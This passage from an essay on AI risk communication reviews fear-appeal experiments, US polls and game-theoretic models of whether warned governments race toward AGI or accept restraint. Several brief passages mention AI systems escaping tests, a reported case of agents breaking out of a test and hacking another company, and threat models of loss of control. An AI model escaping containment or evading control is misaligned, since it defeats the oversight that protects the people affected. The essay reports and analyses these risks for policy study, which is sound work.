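| A rival makes a credible offer of restraint | They see no need for an agreement | They reconsider whether to race | They respond slowly, because racing now seems safe to them |

The evidence leaders ask for is the closest parallel to the experiment with search results. An outsider could check whether a government commissions tests that might produce unwelcome results, and whether those results reach decision-makers. Much of this would be secret, though, and a government could hide bad news from its rivals while studying it closely.

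Spending on safety is easier to see but also easier to misread. A government that denies the danger might fund a small institute to quiet its critics. A calculating government that accepts the danger might spend little if it thinks safety work would let a rival take the lead.

A country's response to a credible offer of restraint is the most informative sign of whether its racing is defensive, because the offer changes the remedy while leaving the danger much the same, as the better fear appeal experiments do. Suppose country B's rival lets inspectors into the rival's computing centres. If country B was racing only because it thought restraint was hopeless, it now has a reason to reconsider. If it carries on as before, either its leaders still don't trust the offer or they wanted to win all along. Such offers are rare, so this test will often come too late to be useful.

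The answer may also differ within one government. A president may be in denial while the defence ministry is making a calculated choice and the finance ministry is thinking mainly about economic growth.

### Why the diagnosis changes the cure

The leaders of country A need to become less afraid before they can think about the danger, so a speaker should follow Witte's advice and talk only about the remedy. The remedy could be a step the president can take this month, such as ordering a test of the country's most capable system. The speaker could present it as a choice, in case the president also feels pushed. The president probably wouldn't read a draft treaty, having decided there is nothing to make a treaty about.

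Calming country B's leaders would achieve little, because they aren't racing to relieve their fear. They need a joint option they think is better than racing. Good news about a rival, such as intelligence that its programme is years behind, might still slow them down, but it would do so by changing their calculation, and it would have to be true. Telling them that AGI is safer than they think could make matters worse, because their fear of losing control is one of their reasons to prefer restraint.

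Country C's leaders need both evidence that their safeguards are failing and a credible agreement, and the order may matter. They play down the danger partly because they see no alternative to racing, and as long as they see none, they won't welcome the evidence. A credible agreement would give them a way to act on it, which might make it easier for them to look at.

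## How the public has responded to warnings about AI

Several researchers have tested warnings about AI on the public, though nobody seems to have tested them on governments. These experiments give some idea of whether frightened people deny the danger, support limits on AI or want their own country to build it first. Few of the researchers asked whether people thought a remedy would work, so it is often unclear why people responded as they did.

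### A fearful article and a hopeful one

The closest test comes from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, whose author, Johanna, posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk, or no article. All three articles explained that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one began with the risks, then covered the efforts.

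| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What seemed to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk from AI | The fearful article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one | Fear raised it, but readers found the fearful article less credible |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it, without significant differences between them | Fear, belief that regulation works, and the article's credibility |
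| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article raised it most | Fear increased support and hope reduced it |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | The fearful and hopeful articles raised it slightly | Both fear and hope |

People rated the existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Of those who read the fearful article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The article also cut the share of 1s to a third of the control group's. If a danger without a remedy drove people into denial, that share should have risen. Readers of the fearful article were also more inclined to find out about the risks, whereas avoidance would have made them less inclined.

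Readers of the hopeful article supported regulation most on average, though the difference from the other two groups could be due to chance. Johanna attributes this result at least partly to readers' belief that regulation would be effective, known as response efficacy, which Johanna measured. But Johanna randomly assigned only the articles, so people who already liked the idea of regulation may have rated it as more effective for that reason.

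The mixed article came second on perceived risk and had no significant advantage on regulation. Under Witte's account, it should have done best because it presented both a threat and some grounds for confidence.

The more hopeful people felt, the less they supported a pause. This would make sense if their hope came from hearing that others were already working on the problem, since good news about safety research can make a pause seem unnecessary. A campaigner who wants an AGI treaty therefore needs to build confidence in the treaty itself, because general optimism about AI safety could reduce support for it.

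A few minutes after readers finished the fearful article, the questionnaire gave them two remedies they could support, so they did not quite receive a warning without a remedy. It described a federal agency like the one that approves drugs, and it summarised the arguments about a pause. Both remedies were American policies, and confidence in an American regulator is weak evidence of whether people expect other countries to hold back.

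Readers' doubts about the fearful article could be a defensive response. But the hopeful article was also more optimistic about the danger, so readers who thought the fearful one was exaggerated may simply have been giving their opinion of it.

Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution. It was Johanna's first study of this kind, and there was only a summer to write it up. The study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and when a researcher tests many outcomes, a few are likely to look significant by chance. Johanna also found it hard to choose between statistical methods. A forum commenter pointed out that the study used only one article for each emotion, so something else about an article, such as its examples, could have caused the differences. Like most fear appeal experiments, this one measured opinions and intentions right after people read the message.

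### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are much more pessimistic about warnings of extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

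Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which can also involve mass death, did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The first claim relies on terror management theory, whose predictions have often failed to replicate. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to warnings about AI.

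Their test can't supply that evidence because it doesn't measure defensiveness. Someone who picks an extinction message as the least compelling may be avoiding a frightening thought, but they may also find the message implausible or be more worried about losing their job. The test also doesn't show whether people think they can do anything about the danger, since it only asks them to choose between messages.

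The method also ranks messages only against one another. Suppose 5 people in 100 would sign a petition with no message, 20 after a message about extinction and 30 after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message almost every time, even though it quadrupled signatures. Johanna's experiment had a control group, so it could show that a message about catastrophe was better than none. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so their results don't support their suggestion that a popular movement focused on catastrophic risk could be counterproductive.

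It is also unclear how well the ranking predicts political action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This would make jobs the most compelling theme but a poor way to get people to write to their representatives. The messages about children don't seem to have this drawback, and they had the most consistent scores.

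The researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation. This gives them a reason to favour the kind of campaign they know how to run, but no obvious reason to play down the risk of extinction, which they consider real.

They advise starting with harms that people already recognise and linking these to reforms that would also help against a catastrophe. For example, public anger about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. The argument has some force, because AI ranked low when they asked people in five countries about important problems, and politicians are under less pressure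 to resist lobbyists on an issue that few voters put first.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the main risk of this strategy is that a campaign could stall after winning something minor, such as an age limit for chatbots. They also worry that opponents could dismiss the concerns as moral panic. If the aim is an international limit on AGI, another problem is that a government could protect children from chatbots and retrain displaced workers while building AGI as fast as it can. Concern about jobs might even encourage it to race, if voters thought the leading country would get the new industries. Speakers who mainly fear extinction but talk only about jobs may also lose people's trust if their real motive comes out later, which they can avoid by being open about both concerns.

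One experimental result suggests that speakers don't have to choose between warning about catastrophic risks from AI and warning about its present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some people saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. People remained more worried about present harms than about a catastrophe, which matches the ranking Trippenbach and colleagues found.

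These experiments are evidence against critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They are less informative about fear control, because Hoes and Gilardi compared headlines about different dangers and about benefits, rather than warnings with and without a remedy. Still, the headlines raised fear of a catastrophe, so people did not dismiss them completely.

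### Earlier evidence, and a way to measure efficacy

An earlier study, Alexia Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2023), had similar results with a weaker design. Georgiadis gave 500 Americans and Dutch people a news article or video about the danger and asked them the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, and women changed their estimates more than men did.

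The study had no control group. People who give an estimate, watch a video called "LAST WARNING" and then give another estimate can easily guess which answer the researcher expects. The organisation behind the study campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks. The results are mostly of historical interest, as a record of how little people had thought about the subject. One of the organisation's researchers said that more than 90% of participants had not mentioned AI or robots when they first listed three possible causes of human extinction.

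Georgiadis asked people whether they supported military involvement in developing AI. Support did not rise after the warnings, while people who had become more aware of the risk widely endorsed government regulation. This is weak evidence against the idea that frightened citizens want their armed forces to take over the technology. But people who want the military to stay out of AI may still want their country to stay ahead in it, for example through its companies.

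Neither Georgiadis nor Hoes and Gilardi set out to test whether people's confidence in a remedy explained their reactions. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) shows how researchers could test this. FrameWorks, an American organisation that studies communication on social issues, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Its messages concerned biased AI systems, such as those that disadvantage Black Americans in health care, a much less extreme danger than extinction.

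In the questionnaire, people separately rated their confidence that their government can create effective policies to reduce bias in AI, that companies can reduce it, and that "we, as a society" can. FrameWorks calls the first two "proxy efficacy" because they concern someone else acting on a person's behalf. Most people will never negotiate an AI treaty or design a safe system, so confidence in those who might is probably more relevant to them than confidence in themselves.

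Two of the messages also come close to being the same warning with and without a remedy. One criticises companies for putting profit first and ends by saying that society must act, without explaining how. The other makes nearly the same criticism but also describes a future in which companies publish their data and have to obey rules. A similar pair of messages about AGI, with questions about whether other governments would keep an agreement, would test the argument about racing far better than the existing experiments do.

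### When the warning mentions a rival

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told a sample of Americans that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read a short news article with one of three messages:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
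- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone.

Zhang and Dafoe asked all respondents whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. They also asked whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

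Most of the messages had little effect on opinion, but the one quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27%. It did not reliably increase support for cooperation. The nationalist message did not noticeably increase support for military investment, perhaps because people had already heard that China was spending billions.

People who read the Musk message, which described a danger involving a rival, became less keen to compete. This is the reverse of what the argument about racing predicts. However, the danger was the race itself, and anyone who believes that racing leads to a catastrophic war has a reason to stop. The result can't be applied to every frightening message about AI, because a warning that AGI will make its owner all-powerful gives people a reason to get it first.

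There is also some doubt that the effect is real. The Hawking message made the same claim about war and had little effect. Testing three messages on two policies gave six comparisons, and one could have looked important by chance. If the effect is real, the quotation or the wording may have mattered more than the danger described.

Most people did not see cooperation with China and more military investment as opposites. On average they weakly agreed with both, and their answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Of those who favoured cooperation, 29% also favoured more military investment. Those who had read the Musk message were more likely to treat the policies as alternatives, and Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people who warn of an arms race need to explain the trade-off. Readers who don't see that military investment makes cooperation harder can fear a race and still support both policies.

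In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on various AI problems. The average answers ranged from 40%, for preventing surveillance that violates privacy, to 48%, for making AI systems follow human values. These questions measured something close to collective efficacy, and the answers suggest that Americans doubted the two countries would cooperate but hadn't given up hope. But this was a separate exercise, so it doesn't show whether the more hopeful people responded differently to the warnings.

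A few tiny pilot experiments have used a more dramatic scenario. In the first, about half of 42 members of an online group imagined being the American president and learning that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself. Of those who read the scenario, 38% authorised a military strike. Yet the scenario's readers also gave higher estimates than the other members of the chance that the two countries would eventually cooperate. For mutual inspections of AI laboratories, for instance, their estimate was 28% rather than 23%. Two follow-ups with 39 and 40 Americans, one using the strike scenario and the other a discussion of whom to trust with very powerful AI, found no significant change in attitudes to cooperation. In the follow-up with the strike scenario, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, but the two groups favoured cooperation about equally.

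These results are only suggestive because the sample was so small, but they fit Zhang and Dafoe's finding that people can support cooperation and self-help at the same time. Someone may want a joint AI project in general and still order an attack when advisers say a rival is about to win.

Surveys about American leadership in AI need similarly careful interpretation. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of the US leading the world in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. Ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical. RAND concludes that the public largely shares the government's wish to win the race.

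But RAND asked about leadership without mentioning safety or anything else people might have to give up for it. People who knew more about AI applications considered American leadership more important, but they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that supporters of leadership are often attracted by AI's opportunities, while worry about China comes from attitudes to China in general. If so, a calmer warning about AI would do little to reduce support for American leadership or worry about China.

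### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in early September reached far more people than any of these experiments. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that the warnings had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. They also wrote that most people know AI as a slightly better search engine, so their own experience gives them little reason to expect a catastrophe. This may have limited the warnings' effect.

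Two pollsters each asked the same question before and after the warnings, which gives a rough idea of what changed. Quinnipiac University asked about harm from AI in people's daily lives in March, as Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports, and again at the end of September for Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society, as Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports.

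Other comparisons involve different pollsters and questions. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey on whether AI was likely to destroy humanity, while Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a mid-September 2026 Politico poll. On the pace of development, RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives January figures for voters, and Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives October figures for all adults.

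| Opinion | Before | After | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% | 53% | Yes |
| AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% | 39% | Yes |
| AI could destroy humanity | 53% | 63% | No |
| AI is developing too fast | 59% | 64% | No |

The two repeated questions show almost no change. The Reuters/Ipsos poll had a 3-point margin of error, so chance could explain its rise. The 10-point increase in the third row is larger, but it compares people who thought destruction "somewhat or very likely" with people who saw a risk of it. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of those in the Politico poll saw a moderate risk, which is milder than the word "fear" suggests.

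The warnings may have had an effect that the repeated questions did not measure, since neither was about extinction. A person could come to believe that AI might kill everyone in ten years and still expect it to be useful this week. Some of the increases may also have had causes other than the warnings. The public had heard that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, and AI data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections.

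Concern about extinction had been growing for longer, mostly among liberals. YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 Americans in April 2023 and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. In late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

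Conservatives' views may have held steady as a defensive response, but there are simpler explanations. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump opposed slowing AI development for fear of giving China an advantage, and Republicans may have adopted his view. They may also have found the evidence unconvincing.

### Fear, helplessness and action

Polls from earlier in 2026 suggest many Americans had little confidence in their government's ability to deal with AI. RealClearPolling cites a Fox News poll in which 36% of voters were confident the federal government could properly regulate AI, down from 39% in 2023. In May, two-thirds of Americans thought the government would not make policies to ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to *CBS News poll finds most doubt government will ensure AI used appropriately* (2026). Both questions measure what FrameWorks calls proxy efficacy, although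 Fox News asked what the government is able to do and CBS asked what it will do.

Both polls came before September, so they can't show whether the warnings made people feel more helpless. The later polls contain only indirect evidence. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Ortutay and Sanders report that few people thought either major party was better at handling AI. But people can distrust companies and parties and still believe that a good law would work.

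People supported remedies despite their low confidence. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most people wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

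If widespread doubt about the government had pushed the public into fear control, more people would probably call the danger exaggerated or lose interest in limits on AI. The polls don't show this, but they could miss it. An average can hide a frightened minority who stopped following the news, and people who avoid the subject may also avoid surveys about it. Respondents can also say they support a safety standard without having to act on that support.

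SmarterArticles asks why so many Americans fear extinction from AI but so few have acted on that fear. Many have kept using the technology, and in the October 2025 survey, 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can use chatbots without denying the risk of extinction, since giving up a chatbot would barely reduce that risk. Trippenbach and colleagues identify a group of enthusiastic AI users who join protests more often than average and worry a great deal about AI's effect on their jobs.

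Political action would be a better test, but these polls measured opinions, not how many people called their representatives, joined a campaign or changed their vote because of the warnings. Inaction could also have several causes. People might feel helpless, which would fit Witte's model, or think that extinction is possible but less urgent than paying the rent. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Some people who told pollsters they feared for human survival may therefore have been thinking of a different danger from the one Coxon described.

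There is little sign that the warnings made Americans want to race. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than keeping a lead over other countries, and 23% said the opposite. In the October poll, slightly under half considered competing with China extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. The Reuters/Ipsos results differ from RAND's mainly because Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between safety and leadership, while RAND asked about leadership alone. Neither poll asked people to suppose that a rival would carry on if the United States slowed down, which is when frightened governments would race, according to the argument about AGI.

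## The argument that warned states will race, premise by premise

Without direct tests on governments, the claim that warned governments will race is only as strong as its premises. There are four:

1. Warnings about AGI make leaders feel more threatened.
2. Leaders doubt that rivals would keep an agreement to hold back.
3. Governments respond to a threat, and to their confidence in a remedy, much as individual people do.
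4. Racing looks like the best option left.

The warning also has to affect whether a government races. If the government would have raced anyway because its generals wanted the technology, the warning did not cause the race.

### Whether warnings make leaders feel more threatened

Johanna's readers rated the danger from AI higher after a single article, and leaders have more reason than most people to take threats seriously, since dealing with them is part of the job. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the technology can really do. An AGI that could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike may be impossible, but a government that thinks its rival is about to build one may still attack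 first.

Leaders may also suspect that a warning is a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives alarming evidence from its competitor has to wonder whether the competitor just wants it to slow down.

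In the model, the labs' fear of losing their place in the race makes them demand so much evidence of danger before acting that even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the tendency of some physical systems to lag behind the forces acting on them. A lab in the model can also undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing only what makes a warning look more severe. Rivals find a warning most credible when they are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves.

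Suppose an American agency sends Beijing the results of five tests in which an AI system tried to escape, but withholds the results of 15 others in which it behaved well. If Chinese officials suspect this, they may ignore the five results, even though the results are genuine. Sending all 20 would look less alarming but might be more persuasive.

The model is about labs and may not apply to governments, which have their own spies and scientists to check a rival's evidence but probably also have more reason to suspect deception. A government that dismisses a warning as a trick won't race out of fear of AGI, but it might still conclude that its rival is ahead and wants to stay ahead.

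Even leaders who believe a warning may respond differently, because fear of losing control of AGI is a reason to slow down, while fear of a rival controlling it is a reason to build it first.

### Whether leaders expect rivals to cheat

Arms races are expensive and treaties could save money, but successful arms control treaties are rare. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites Coe and Vaynman's explanation that letting inspectors see enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets a rival could use in a war.

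AI makes this problem worse, because hospitals, banks and armies can use much the same systems. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where inspectors could tell military from civilian uses only by prying into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that would make military AI recognisable.

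Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, but they are more hopeful about one limited to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. With current methods, a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which rivals can detect from abroad. No economy depends on superintelligence yet, so inspectors could check for it without examining everything else. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

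AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is more pessimistic about how well rivals can follow each other's progress. Both views have some merit, since a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show how capable the system inside has become.

A warning that reaches both sides might also reduce their distrust. In Defence in Depth's *Avoiding War, Making Peace* (2018), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow gives an example from the Cold War. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Soviet and American leaders tried to deter each other by building up their arsenals and placing weapons in provocative positions, which made both feel less secure. According to Lebow, this spiral ended after each side learned from the Cuban missile crisis how much the other also feared war.

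Washington and Beijing might likewise trust each other more if each knew that the other was afraid of losing control of AGI. But Soviet and American leaders learned of each other's fear by almost going to war, and fear is much easier to fake in a summit speech about AI safety.

Leaders will almost certainly distrust their rivals to some degree, but the argument that warned states will race holds only if their distrust is so strong that an agreement isn't worth the risk.

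### Whether governments respond as people do

Most participants in fear appeal experiments were students or members of the public. Some of the best evidence about leaders comes from Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who studied ten cases in which one country tried and failed to deter another from using force. They found that leaders were more likely to challenge an opponent when they felt vulnerable at home or abroad than when they simply saw an opportunity.

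Lebow attributes many of these leaders' mistakes to "defensive avoidance", as described by Leon Mann and Irving Janis, one of the psychologists behind the dental hygiene experiment. Leaders realise that a policy is risky and look for a better one. If they give up hope of finding one, they settle for the least bad option, exaggerate its advantages and avoid or dismiss warnings about it.

In 1969, for example, Egypt's leaders could not accept Israel's hold on the Sinai peninsula but lacked the strength to retake it. They began a limited war of attrition and persuaded themselves that Israel would not escalate. Israel responded by bombing targets deep inside Egypt.

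This kind of avoidance can spread through a government because officials learn which reports their superiors want to read. Lebow found that this happened in Germany in 1914, in the United States before China entered the Korean War, and in India before its 1962 war with China.

These cases fit the argument about AGI better than the health experiments do. People who found a health warning too frightening mostly did nothing, whereas Egypt's leaders started a war. A government that saw no hope of an agreement might similarly decide to race and then dismiss evidence that its own systems were unsafe.

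However, Lebow and Stein mostly studied failures of deterrence, because these leave plenty of records, while a success may look like nothing happening. Lebow accepts that the same pressures may have been present when deterrence worked, so the cases can't show how often vulnerable leaders act recklessly. Some of the leaders were also fairly clear-sighted. When Egypt attacked Israel again in 1973, its leaders knew Israel was stronger and expected heavy losses, but they thought doing nothing would be worse. States could start an AGI race after making the same kind of calculation.

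The political scientist Joshua Kertzer asked more broadly whether elites respond to experiments as the public does. He combined 26 studies that had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Only 19 of the 162 treatments had significantly different effects on the two groups after he corrected for the number of tests.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed this result but noticed that few of the treatments had changed anyone's answers much. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. A treatment that affects nobody makes the two groups look alike even if they differ. Of the 30 treatments that affected elites, 19 (63%) affected the public differently.

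That 63% is probably too high. Many of the elite samples were small, so an apparently large effect on elites may be partly due to chance, which is unlikely to have produced the same effect in the public sample. But Kertzer's figure of 12% is probably too low, for the reason Guntermann and Lenz give. They also found that elites and the public gave similar answers when they received no treatment (a correlation of 0.87). The two groups may therefore start with similar opinions, but it is unclear whether a warning would change those opinions in the same way.

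Governments also make decisions in groups, and one might hope that a cabinet would correct its members' errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large experiments. They studied biases that tend to favour aggressive policies:

- Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it.
- The intentionality bias is the tendency to assume that other people's actions are deliberate.
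- Risk seeking in the domain of losses is the tendency to gamble when every option looks bad.

Groups were about as biased as individuals. A cabinet discussion might therefore do little to stop ministers from undervaluing a rival's offer of restraint or gambling on a race because the alternatives look grim.

A leader's advisers may matter more. In a talk at the University of Michigan, Kertzer (2022) presented research on 2,881 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The research concluded that advisers' attitudes to the use of force influenced what the country did. Two governments could therefore hear the same warning and respond differently because one has more hawkish advisers.

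Calm officials can race too, so the argument doesn't depend on governments behaving like frightened people. That psychology matters more once a race has begun, because leaders like Egypt's in 1969 might ignore a credible offer or bad news about safety.

### Whether racing is the best option left

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They might also think holding back alone would achieve little. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing labs during an AI takeoff. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. If only one lab holds back, the others still gain just as much by speeding up, so the race doesn't slow down.

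Companies may race towards AGI even if reaching it has a negative expected value for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which this happens when the market is large enough.

An invented example shows when the same thing could happen to a government. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost the government 100, and that a rival's sole victory would cost it s. The chance of a catastrophe is d if both countries race and e if only the rival builds AGI. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning. The government's expected losses are then:

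racing: 100d + (1 − d)s/2

restraint alone: 100e + (1 − e)s

Let d be 0.2, e be 0.15 and s be 60. The expected loss from racing is 44, with 20 from the risk of catastrophe and 24 from the risk of losing the race. The expected loss from unilateral restraint is 66, with 15 from the risk of catastrophe and 51 from the risk of losing. If these are its only options, the government races.

Now suppose the rival offers joint restraint and will comply with probability q. If the government accepts, it loses nothing if the rival complies and 66 if the rival cheats. Its expected loss from accepting is therefore 66(1 − q), which is less than 44 if q is greater than one third. The table shows how this threshold changes with the government's beliefs.

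| What the government believes | d | e | s | Loss from racing | Loss from restraint alone | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.15 | 60 | 44 | 66 | Above 33% |
| AGI is much more dangerous | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 | 65 | 76 | Above 14% |
| A rival's victory would be worse | 0.2 | 0.15 | 90 | 56 | 91.5 | Above 39% |
| Stopping alone removes most of the danger | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60 | 65 | 64 | None |

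As in the earlier treaty example, a shared danger makes an agreement easier to accept, while a bigger prize for the rival makes it harder. But if the government is certain that its rival will cheat, racing is the better choice in each of the first three rows.

In the last row, restraint is slightly better than racing even if the rival cheats. With s at 60, this can happen only if the chance of catastrophe in a race is above about 43%. Below that, racing is better even if holding back unilaterally would remove the danger entirely. The last row is also more realistic with two competitors than with several, because one country's withdrawal may hardly reduce the danger if four others are still racing.

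The example also shows how a warning could cause a race. With d and e at their starting values, a government that puts the harm from a rival's victory, s, below about 11 will hold back even if it has no trust in the rival. If a briefing then convinces it that the winner would dominate everyone else, raising s to 60, it will race unless it thinks the rival has at least a one in three chance of complying. A briefing that raised only its estimate of the danger would not have this effect unless the government thought that holding back alone would do little to reduce that danger.

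A government that is more confident of winning also needs more confidence that its rival will comply. If the government at the starting point thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, its loss from racing is only 29.6, and it needs to be 55% confident that the rival will comply. The country in the lead may therefore be the hardest to persuade.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions whether danger encourages restraint. It models the effect of a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows people how dangerous AGI is. In the model, a warning shot barely slows a winner-takes-all race, and speeds it up if competitors rate their own prospects above their rivals'. The exception is a disaster severe enough that governments change the incentives, for instance by making developers liable for harm or requiring the winner to share its gains.

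The invented example can partly reconcile these views. Suppose that losing to a rival would be as bad as a catastrophe, so that s is 100. Holding back alone then means a loss of 100 however dangerous AGI is, so no warning shot gives the government a reason to stop on its own. But if an agreement is on offer, greater danger makes it easier to accept. When the chance of catastrophe in a race rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance of the rival complying that the government needs in order to accept falls from 40% to 25%.

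Sharing the winner's gains would make an offer easier to accept. If sharing cut s from 60 to 20, the threshold at the starting point would fall from 33% to 12.5%. Gan finds a similar effect among labs. If every lab published its findings about AI capabilities immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

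Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions of people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
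- **Loss of control.** AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage before others caught up, which would leave its engineers little time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions, so the United States might lose the democracy it was racing to defend.

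According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, could not tell how far the American project had got, or thought they could still win. If rivals had not noticed its importance, there would be no race. They could probably tell how far such a large project had got. And if they thought they could still win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

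They acknowledge that racing is tempting. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build the system, despite the risk to everyone.

But they argue that governments don't face only these two options. They describe the choice between racing and cooperating as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a state should expect to do better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine.

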